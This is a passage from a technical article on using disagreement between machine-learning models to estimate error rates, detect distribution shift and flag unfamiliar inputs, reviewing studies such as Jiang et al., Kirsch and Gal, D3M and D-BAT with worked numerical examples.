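(1 − 2*a*)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1)/(2*A*₂₃ − 1).

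Suppose the three pairs agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of inputs. The right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81 and its square root is 0.9, so component 1 is wrong 5% of the time. The same calculation gives error rates of 10% and 20% for components 2 and 3. Taking the positive root assumes that the components do better than guessing, because components wrong 95%, 90% and 80% of the time would have the same agreement rates.

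If every pair of components agrees on 82% of inputs, the formula gives each component an error rate of 10%. But if each component fails on 10% of inputs and each pair fails together on 8%, as in the earlier example, every pair agrees on 96% and the formula gives an error rate of 2%. The three equations fit perfectly in both cases, so an engineer couldn't detect the wrong estimate from the agreement rates. A fourth component would provide six equations for four unknowns, which the engineer could check for consistency. However, four components that share errors equally would also pass that check, with all six pairs agreeing on 96% of inputs.

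Medicine has the same problem when there is no definitive test for a disease. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a method that uses the same tests in several populations. It assumes that each test is equally accurate in every population and that the results are independent once the patient's true condition is known. Two tests and two populations are enough, because there are six unknowns (two error rates for each test and the frequency of the disease in each population) and six independent frequencies to observe. An engineer could treat day and night as the two populations for a pair of vision systems, but would have to assume that both systems work as well at night as by day, which is often in doubt.

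Other methods use more of the data. In earlier work that the 2017 paper builds on, Platanios and colleagues estimated error rates from agreement rates by solving an optimisation problem. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses covariances, which measure how far two classifiers' answers vary together, and a similar measure for groups of three. In its model, the covariance of any pair is the product of one number for each classifier, so it can be factored in much the same way as the agreement rates above.

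*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement equations of Platanios and colleagues but calls their application to independent classifiers flawed and logically inconsistent. It also points out that *n* two-class classifiers can produce 2ⁿ patterns of votes, which an agreement rate reduces to a single number. The lost detail can matter even when the classifiers fail independently within each class. Suppose that 10% of the parts on a production line are defective, and that each of three classifiers misses half of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. Each classifier is wrong on 6.8% of parts. Every pair agrees on 91.5%, from which the formula gives an error rate of 4.5%. This estimate is too low because defective parts are harder to classify than sound ones, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described.

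### Two training runs of one network

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of the same neural network design on the same images. On unlabelled test images, the copies disagreed with each other about as often as each of them was wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of images. The result is more surprising when the training images are the same, because one would expect such similar networks to disagree much less.

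The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and random starting point | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Random starting point only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the two runs used the same images, the disagreement rate was about three percentage points below the error rate. Jiang and colleagues found similar results on two other image collections and with other network designs. For runs on the same data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a monitor that treated the two as equal would usually underestimate the error rate somewhat. The disagreement rate also tracked small differences in error caused by changes to a network's width, depth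 or training settings.

The two networks in the MIT image experiment had different designs, but their disagreement rate of 23.3% was also close to ResNet-50's error rate of 25.2%. However, the two rates count partly different images. They are close because the roughly 5,300 errors that ResNet-50 shared with VGG-16, which don't count as disagreements, were nearly offset by the roughly 4,400 disagreements in which ResNet-50 was right.

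Something similar happens between training runs. Jiang and colleagues report that many images have more disagreement than error and many have less, but the totals balance. This counts against one simple explanation for the regularity, that every image is either easy, so all runs get it right, or so hard that each run guesses at random. If that were true, error and disagreement would match on every image.

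### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues proved that the totals must balance on average over many training runs if the runs are well calibrated as a group. Here, confidence is the share of runs that vote for an answer. For example, if the task is to tell cats from dogs, calibration requires that 80% of all the images on which 80% of runs vote "cat" show cats.

Two runs chosen at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A run mislabels 20% of the cats, which make up 80% of these images, and 80% of the dogs, which make up the other 20%, so its error rate is 16% + 16%, also 32%. For any voting share *q*, both rates are 2*q*(1 − *q*), so they also match over the whole collection. A second run can stand in for the correct label because, among images with the same voting share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the labels.

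If only 60% of those images showed cats, a run would be wrong on 44% of them. Two runs would still disagree on 32%, because comparing their answers doesn't involve the correct labels.

The calibration condition is strong. When all the runs vote for the same answer, the voting share is 100%, and calibration requires that answer to be right every time, so no image can get the same wrong answer from every run. If some images do, the error and disagreement rates can still be equal, but only if extra disagreement on other images offsets the shared errors.

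Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. An engineer can rely on the disagreement rate only after checking that the runs are calibrated on the new data. That check requires labels, and an engineer who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the note.

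Kirsch and Gal also show that the theory doesn't need a second network. If a single network gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and its answers are drawn at random in those proportions, its probabilities already imply an error rate. The calculation is the same as for two networks, and the predicted rate is correct under the same condition. The disagreement that Jiang and colleagues describe is therefore a model's own estimate of its error, and it is only as reliable as the model's confidence.

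Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration holds up by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when someone monitoring the system would most want to rely on the guarantee.

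However, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement on both sets of images, which Kirsch and Gal acknowledge calibration doesn't explain. An engineer may reasonably treat a rise in disagreement as a sign that error has risen, but has no guarantee of how much.

Jiang and colleagues had tried larger shifts themselves, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate in all but three cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

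Another method needs less computation because it uses only one network. It sets a confidence threshold so that, on labelled familiar data, the share of answers below the threshold equals the error rate. On new data, the share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. According to Kirsch and Gal, Garg and colleagues (2022) found that this method gave better estimates than disagreement between runs, though it too became less accurate as the shift grew.

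### Estimates that allow for a shift

A disagreement rate may also be useful for comparing many networks. When researchers plot each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall near a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that when this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of networks also tend to fall on a line, with largely the same slope and intercept.

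Researchers can draw the agreement line without labels for the new data and then use it as the accuracy line. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 95% of familiar inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 70%. On the line through these two results, each drop of one percentage point on familiar data corresponds to a drop of two on new data. A network that is 92% accurate on familiar data should then be about 74% accurate on the new data.

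The method needs a collection of networks and some labelled familiar data. Baek and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods, but they say the pattern isn't universal. They suggest first checking whether the agreement rates fall on a line. This check gives a helpful warning when they don't, but it tests only the half of the pattern that needs no labels.

Another approach is to look for a worst case. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) groups Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 work on "disagreement discrepancy" with methods that search for a critic, a second classifier chosen so that its disagreement with the deployed model changes as much as possible between familiar and new data. If the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of familiar inputs and 23% of new ones, the gap is 20 points, so a model with a 5% error rate on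 familiar data would have an error rate of at most 25% on the new data.

This bound holds if the model disagrees with the true labels no more than it disagrees with the critic. This assumption is much weaker than independence, because the critic is built to disagree with the model. It can still fail if the search misses a critic that disagrees more, or if the truth is more complicated than any classifier the search considers. Nguyen and colleagues add that these methods need continued access to the training data and tend to raise alarms about harmless shifts.

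### An alarm for a batch of inputs

Nguyen and colleagues turned the search for a contrary classifier into a monitor called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It is meant to warn when a shift has made a model less accurate, but not when the shift is harmless. It doesn't estimate the new error rate.

In the ideal version, the monitor considers every classifier that does well on the training data and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If even this classifier disagrees no more on new inputs than on familiar ones, the training data probably settle the new cases too. If it disagrees much more, the deployed model's answers there are partly guesswork. Searching through all those classifiers is impractical for a large network, so D3M samples alternatives:

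1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The system's prediction is the class with the highest probability after averaging over that range.
2. **Record disagreement on familiar data.** D3M draws a batch of familiar inputs that the network has not trained on. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch, measures how often each set differs from the system's predictions, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
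3. **Monitor.** In use, D3M collects a batch of the same size and finds its highest disagreement rate in the same way. It raises an alarm if this falls within the top 10% of the recorded values.

Suppose 90% of the familiar batches have a maximum below 24%. A new batch with a maximum of 30% triggers the alarm, and one with 20% does not. Because the alarm covers the top 10%, about one familiar batch in ten will cause a false alarm. Once the values are stored, the monitor can run without the training data, which matters for a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device.

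The alternatives in D3M share all of the network except the variation in its last layer, so they are far from separately built components. Nguyen and colleagues found that the alternatives mostly agreed with the averaged prediction. To create more disagreement, D3M samples each alternative's answers according to their probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. The resulting disagreement is close to a measure of one network's uncertainty over a batch. If the network is confidently wrong about a new kind of input, the alternatives will probably be wrong too.

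Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One model, which predicted heart disease, was trained on patient records from Cleveland and Hungary and then applied to records from Switzerland and Long Beach. Another was trained to classify CIFAR-10 images and then applied to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected in much the same way. The third was used to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data (the Camelyon17 collection). The table gives the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm. Detectron, the strongest competing method overall, retrains networks to disagree with the deployed model each time it checks a batch.

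| Inputs per batch | Heart disease, D3M | Heart disease, Detectron | CIFAR-10.1, D3M | CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | Camelyon17, D3M | Camelyon17, Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 40% | 37% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 54% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 69% | 82% | 74% | 83% | 99% | 96% |

With batches of 100 inputs, D3M detected at least 91% of the shifted batches in every test, and with batches of 200 it detected at least 99%. A deep ensemble, which unlike D3M uses separately trained networks, detected 64%, 68% and 82% with batches of 50. Its detections were based on the spread of its predictions, not a count of disagreements.

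D3M's results varied a lot between training runs. On heart disease with 50 inputs, the average detection rate was 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points, so one run might produce a good monitor and the next a nearly useless one. The averages exclude runs in which more than 10% of familiar batches caused a false alarm, which seems fair because a hospital could apply the same check before using the monitor. The choice of settings is harder to defend, because Nguyen and colleagues selected them partly for the highest detection rate on the shifts. An engineer preparing for an unknown shift couldn't do that, so the published rates are probably optimistic.

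A fourth test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little or no accuracy on patients admitted between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, whose 14-day death rate was 0.8%. It was then given growing proportions of patients over 85, whose rate was 7.8%. Its accuracy fell, and every method in the comparison, including D3M, detected the shift. The first result is more informative because D3M's main advantage over older methods is avoiding false alarms about harmless change.

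The monitor can miss a harmful shift when the deployed model is mediocre. Suppose an equally good alternative already disagrees with that model on 8% of familiar inputs. After a shift, another alternative goes from 1% disagreement to 6%. This rise may reflect real damage, but the maximum disagreement across alternatives has fallen from 8% to 6%, so the monitor raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in this situation, the chance of an alarm is no better than roughly the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor collects. Their remedy is to train a better model, which leaves less room for disagreement on familiar data.

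Their proofs also assume no concept drift, such as a bank redefining what counts as a suspicious payment. If the definition changes but the payments look the same as before, the disagreement rate will not change.

### Why a rate cannot pick out the bad input

Collecting a batch takes time. D3M used batches of 200 patients for the hospital data. The seven hospitals together admitted about 18,000 to 19,000 patients in each half of 2018 and 2019, or roughly 14 a day per hospital, so a single hospital would need about two weeks to fill one batch. The model would keep making predictions in the meantime. Smaller batches fill faster but give noisier estimates. If the true disagreement rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points in a batch of 50 and one point in a batch of 1,000.

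An average can also hide a serious failure that affects few inputs. Suppose one scanner, which supplies 1% of a hospital's images, develops a fault. Two components that used to disagree on 5% of its images now disagree on all of them. The overall disagreement rate rises from 5% to just under 6%. In a batch of 1,000 images, chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so the rise would be easy to miss. Tracking each scanner separately would reveal the fault at once, but only if someone had thought to divide the data that way.

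When the rate does rise clearly, someone still has to find the cause. If disagreement goes from 5% to 10% in a batch of 1,000 inputs, a reviewer has 100 disagreements to check, about 50 of which would have been expected without any shift. Checking all 100 would probably turn up some of the new errors, but the errors that both components share would be among the 900 inputs on which the components agreed.

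## Whether models disagree on unfamiliar inputs

An alarm has to pick out individual inputs, which an overall disagreement rate can't do. One reason to compare models is the hope that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If several flexible curves are fitted to the same four points on a graph, they meet at those points but spread apart beyond the last one, where no data constrains them. Training data should constrain separately trained networks in the same way, leaving them free to differ on inputs unlike that data.

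In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out that researchers usually demonstrate disagreement on unfamiliar inputs using toy problems with few dimensions. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers, and it isn't obvious that networks behave the same way on inputs that large.

### Why models may guess alike

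Networks can give different answers on inputs that their training data doesn't cover, but they won't necessarily do so. A network's answer on such inputs depends on its architecture and training method, which two components often share, along with most of their data. ReLU networks, for instance, tend to become very confident far from their training data, and two of them can be confident of the same wrong class.

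Networks also tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits the data and ignore the rest, which is called simplicity bias. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with handwritten digits, coloured so that every 1 was pink, every 5 was orange, and so on. Colour and shape predicted the digit equally well in training, but colour is easier to learn. When the researchers coloured the digits at random, an ordinary network was right 12.3% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

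A pink 5 is an unfamiliar input for such a network, because every pink digit in its training data was a 1. A second network trained on the same images would probably also learn to classify by colour. Both would then classify the pink 5 as a 1 with high confidence, and the arbitrator would not raise an alarm.

### Measuring disagreement in bits

Comparing top answers ignores how sure each model is. Researchers who can see the models' probabilities often use entropy instead, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a model gives class *k* the probability *p*ₖ, its entropy in bits is

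*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A model that is certain has an entropy of zero. With two classes, the maximum is one bit, at 50/50. For a group of models, there are two ways to use this formula. Ensemble entropy comes from averaging the models' probabilities first and then calculating the entropy of the average. Average entropy comes from calculating each model's entropy first and then averaging the results. The difference between them measures disagreement and is called mutual information:

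mutual information = ensemble entropy − average entropy.

Here are four cases with two models and two classes:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 90/10 | 60/40 | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.09 bits |

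If two models each assign 50% probability to the same two classes, they are very uncertain but agree completely. This is the right response to a speed sign so blurred that it could be a 30 or an 80. If each model is certain of a different class, all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Ensemble entropy is one bit in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Mutual information and a comparison of labels don't always agree on which models differ more. If two models assign probabilities of 60/40 and 40/60 to the same two labels, their top labels differ, which would trigger an arbitrator that compares labels, but their mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Models that assign 90/10 and 60/40 have the same top label but three times as much mutual information. Results for one measure may therefore not apply to the other.

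Most experiments measure these quantities on a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions from several training runs of one network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) cites evidence that this simple method beats more complex ways of estimating uncertainty on many tasks. Many researchers took disagreement among the ensemble's members as a sign that the model lacked training data similar to the input.

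### Five networks and nine collections of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis tested that interpretation on large photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet categories, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. They then mixed test photographs from those categories with images from nine other collections. These included photographs of similar categories that the networks had not been trained on, wildlife, surface textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, microscope images of bowel tissue and random noise. None of the images from the other collections belonged to the 200 categories, so any label the networks gave them was wrong.

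The test measured how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The table shows the AUROC for four of the collections and the average over all nine.

| Score | Similar categories | Caltech-45 | Openimage-O | iNaturalist | Mean of all nine |
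|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 78.2% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Energy of a single network | 76.0% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Ensemble entropy | 79.7% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Average entropy | 79.8% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 77.9% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Average energy | 77.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 92.4% | 90.2% |

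Xia and Bouganis found that disagreement among five networks was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of a single network's predictions. The gap was largest on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They also measured the share of images of one kind, familiar or unfamiliar, that a detector misjudges when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other kind right. On iNaturalist, that share was 90% for disagreement and 59% for a single network's entropy.

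This seems to have happened because unfamiliar images mostly made each network's own prediction uncertain. Networks that all spread their probability over many classes have little room to disagree confidently, as with the pair that predicted 60/40 and 40/60. Unfamiliar images therefore had high average entropy but often low mutual information. In most of the comparisons, familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy also had similar levels of disagreement, so disagreement added little even as a supplement to average entropy.

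The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement did best. This collection consists of unfamiliar images that a trained network had labelled with confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the five networks were also more confident on these images, which allowed their predictions to differ more. This exception matters more for a monitor than one collection in nine would suggest, because a second system is useful only when the primary system is not already visibly unsure. However, it is only one collection, and no score was close to reliable even there. A single network's entropy reached 76.5% and ensemble entropy 79.2%.

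The best score overall was energy, which uses the network's raw class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. With *v*ₖ for the score of class *k*, it is

energy = −log(e^*v*₁ + e^*v*₂ + …).

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a network that scores two classes 10 and 5 has the same 99.3% confidence as one that scores them 5 and 0. The energies are about −10 and −5, and the higher energy, −5, is a warning that no class matches the input well.

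Although disagreement is a weak signal, ensembles still detect unfamiliar images better than single networks do. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to ordinary averaging. Each network's entropy or energy is an imperfect detector of unfamiliar images, but different networks misjudge different images, so averaging their scores helps cancel out the mistakes. If one network is overconfident about a strange photograph and the other four are not, the average score is still high. An engineer who can see the scores of several networks should therefore average them before trying to measure how much they differ. When products return only an answer, the engineer can only compare the answers.

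### Later tests on images

A more recent benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) partly contradicts this result. It also used ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and scored each method by its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a deep ensemble, this estimate is usually mutual information. The deep ensemble clearly beat the single network on iNaturalist and Textures, two collections that Xia and Bouganis also used.

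The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference. A single network has no disagreement to measure, so its score can't be mutual information, and Xia and Bouganis's table shows that the choice of score matters a good deal. Xia and Bouganis also trained on only 200 categories. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that disagreement detects unfamiliar photographs well or badly.

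*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. A measure based only on top answers did less well because it is zero whenever those answers agree. Arbitrators that compare labels have the same weakness. The paper warns that such rankings depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, such as a new category or a corrupted image.

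Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't necessarily make disagreement better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) tested ensembles of 5, 10 and 100 members, with photographs of house numbers as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar ones. In the larger ensembles, the disagreement scores of familiar images shifted so that they overlapped more with those of some unfamiliar images.

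Giving the members different information may help more. In *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022) added several output stages to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. Each stage used a different amount of the surrounding scene. The appearance and surroundings of a known object, such as a car, usually suggest the same label. If an oversized telephone is in the middle of the road, its surroundings suggest a vehicle but its appearance doesn't, so the outputs diverge.

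On simulated street scenes with one network design, they compared this method with a single output and with a deep ensemble of five networks. They set each detector to catch 95% of the pixels that belonged to strange objects. At that setting, the single output also flagged 22.1% of ordinary pixels, the deep ensemble 20.6% and the outputs with different surroundings 19.9%. They used ensemble entropy as the score, which mixes disagreement with ordinary uncertainty. Their method beat the deep ensemble in most comparisons and needed less computation, but it still flagged too many ordinary pixels for a car to brake at every warning. In one example, an ordinary street sign also made the outputs disagree.

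### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and there are reasons to expect larger ones to disagree less. Kirsch started with an easily calculated case, in which each component is itself a deep ensemble. Suppose the probability that a single network assigns to "cat" varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 16 such networks then has a standard deviation of only 20/√16, or 5 points. Two large ensembles will therefore give nearly the same answer, even on inputs where their individual networks disagree.

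Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first comparing all 24 individually, then 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, disagreement on unfamiliar images of house numbers fell, and AUROC slowly fell too. The drop in AUROC was modest, but he notes that it was as large as the gap between the best detection methods and simple baselines. An engineer could encounter the same problem when comparing two products that each average many similar networks.

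Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network may behave like an ensemble inside because it adds up signals from many units, which he calls implicit ensembling. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing. AUROC still improved slightly with width. It depends only on how the images rank by disagreement, and that ranking can stay the same even if all the scores shrink. But a threshold chosen for small networks would miss more unfamiliar inputs after an upgrade to larger ones. Kirsch also cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which AUROC did get significantly worse for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

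Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement by searching one trained wide network for ten different parts that each classified digits well alone. These parts disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width did. But the parts' ensemble entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the plain entropy of the network they came from. He describes similar attempts on larger pretrained vision models as "mixed but promising".

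Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random feature models, a simpler kind of model that allows exact proofs. The first layer is random and fixed, and only the last layer learns. They proved that when these models have more features than training examples, and so can fit their training data perfectly, the average of infinitely many of them gives the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The spread among the models' predictions is therefore the typical distance between one model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, not how much data is missing.

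Under one special assumption, that the features follow independent bell curves, the old intuition does hold. With *N* training examples and *D* features, the variance among models at a given input is

variance = *r*² × *c*/(*D* − *N* − 1).

Here *r*² is zero at a training example and grows as the examples provide less information about the input, while *c* is the same for every input. Disagreement then rises in unfamiliar regions, as hoped, but it also shrinks as the model grows. With six training examples, going from 20 features to 200 cuts the variance by a factor of about 15. Without the assumption, disagreement may not follow *r*². Dern and colleagues trained models on six examples with ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, and found that disagreement and *r*² differed considerably.

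Their theory covers a simplified kind of regression, so it doesn't prove anything about large image classifiers. But it is consistent with a 2022 study by Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles of four networks with single networks four times as wide. The ensembles' predictions were strongly correlated with those of the single networks, input by input, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

More data reduces disagreement as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues from this that epistemic uncertainty should not be used to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, the range of plausible models narrows until they all give the same predictions. A photograph of a truck would still be unfamiliar, since it shows neither a cat nor a dog, but the models would not disagree about it.

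In medical and other image segmentation, models can disagree very little. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models it tested, the uncertainty attributed to lack of knowledge was much smaller than that attributed to noisy data. The gap was smaller in ensembles, possibly because each member was trained separately from its own starting point.

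These results mostly concern copies of one design. In the theory Kirsch draws on, infinitely wide networks of the same architecture all learn the same function, whatever their starting points. Different architectures needn't converge on one function, so two models with different designs might keep more of their disagreement as they grow, though this is only a conjecture.

### Training networks to disagree

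If separately trained networks don't disagree enough, an engineer can train them to. The networks still have to agree on familiar inputs, or the monitor would raise constant false alarms. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, describe a method for a hospital that wants to find new diseases in its X-rays. At the end of each week, the hospital has a batch of unlabelled images, most of them showing known conditions and some perhaps showing a new one. The method works as follows:

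1. Start with a network that already classifies the known conditions well.
2. Pick one known condition, such as pneumonia, and give that label to every image in the new batch.
3. Continue training on the old, correctly labelled images together with the new batch, and stop as soon as accuracy on separate familiar images starts to fall.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the network and a different label for the batch.
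5. Flag images on which the resulting networks disagree.

The method works because training stops early. A familiar X-ray in the batch resembles many old images with correct labels, which conflict with its false label, so the network learns that label slowly. An image of a new disease resembles fewer old images, so the network learns its false label quickly. At the right moment, all the networks still agree on familiar images, but each gives new ones its own arbitrary label. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a moment exists for a simple network and well-separated groups of data.

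They tested the method by training on half the classes in a collection and treating the other half as new.

| Collection | AUROC, ordinary ensemble of five | AUROC, three networks trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 81% |

On a set of medical images, the average AUROC was 91%, compared with 85% for the best competing method. In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled batch came from new classes, which is far more than a hospital would normally see. Țifrea and colleagues report good results over a broad range of proportions, but the batch must contain at least a few examples of whatever is new. They say the method doesn't suit real-time use. It wouldn't flag the first patient with a new disease until the end of the week.

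Pagliardini and colleagues took a different approach, which they call D-BAT. They train one network normally. They then train another to fit the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first network on a set of unlabelled images. With two classes, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. The penalty for an image is

−log[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

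The quantity in square brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each network's answer were drawn at random from its probabilities. If the original and new networks both assign 90% to an answer, the chance is 18% and the penalty is 1.7. If the new network instead assigns it 10%, the chance is 82% and the penalty falls to 0.2.

With the coloured digits, this forced the new network to stop relying on colour. The better of the two networks was right on 90.2% of randomly coloured digits, up from 12.3% with ordinary training. On images of lymph node tissue, D-BAT raised accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from that hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from another one. The researchers also trained ensembles on five classes of CIFAR-10 and gave them images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90%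 confident in an answer. D-BAT ensembles were mostly less than 70% confident, and their accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

D-BAT depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. In another experiment, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Accuracy with ordinary training was 50%, no better than guessing. D-BAT raised it to 73.3% when the unlabelled images resembled the test images, but only to 58.0% when they showed other objects. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that the new network may find a shortcut. If all the unlabelled photographs have a watermark, for instance, it can copy the original network and reverse its answer only when it detects the watermark, so the two would still agree on every other kind of unfamiliar image.

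D-BAT could make the secondary system more useful in a monitor like the one in the arguing machines experiments, provided the engineer can collect unlabelled examples of the conditions to watch for. But if the engineer trains the secondary system to disagree with the primary system on recordings of driving in snow, the result is close to a snow detector. It would raise warnings in snow even if the primary system were driving well.

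### Robots and separately designed models

No published work appears to have tested whether two current vision or robot models with different architectures and pretraining disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Recent robotics research has mainly monitored a single model, called a policy when it chooses the robot's actions.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether a policy's planned movements stay consistent from one moment to the next. Variation doesn't always indicate failure, because a robot can often complete a task in several ways, and a policy that samples its actions may switch between them. A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by steadily reaching for the wrong cup. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to watch video of the robot and answer questions about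 its progress. This model is built separately from the policy, but it judges the result instead of proposing movements, so its outputs can't be compared directly with the policy's.

Other robot monitors read a policy's internal signals. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that if engineers set these monitors' thresholds using only familiar runs, the monitors can warn too late or not at all when the camera images or instructions change. Comparing two policies might not avoid this problem, because the normal amount of disagreement could also change.

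### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A score that detects unfamiliar inputs may be mediocre at detecting errors, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly.

Hofman and colleagues tested both methods on the same kind of network. To measure error detection, they rejected the images each method was least certain about and measured its accuracy on the rest, at every possible rejection rate. The single network was highly competitive on this test, although a deep ensemble had clearly beaten it at detecting unfamiliar images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* similarly concludes that the best measure for rejecting likely errors is one that matches the task's definition of an error, and that mutual information is better for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

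The MIT image experiment never tested ResNet-50's own confidence as an alarm. Hofman and colleagues' result suggests that, on familiar photographs, confidence alone might have caught many of the same errors. However, they didn't test label disagreement with a differently designed network such as VGG-16, so the size of any advantage over confidence alone is still unknown.

The MIT figures also show that disagreement can be a poor indicator of novelty. Suppose that 1% of the images in use are unfamiliar, and that the two networks disagree on all of those and on 23.3% of the ordinary ones. A person searching the alarms for new conditions would have to go through about 24 of them to find each unfamiliar image, although most of the alarms would still be useful to a person correcting ResNet-50's errors.

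## Comparing language models with one another

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an arbitrator only has to check whether two labels match. Language models write free text, and two correct answers often use different words. If two models are asked for the capital of Australia, one may write "Canberra" and the other "It's Canberra, not Sydney". An arbitrator that looks for identical text would raise a false alarm. One that counts shared words would miss the disagreement between "take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day", which differ by only one word.

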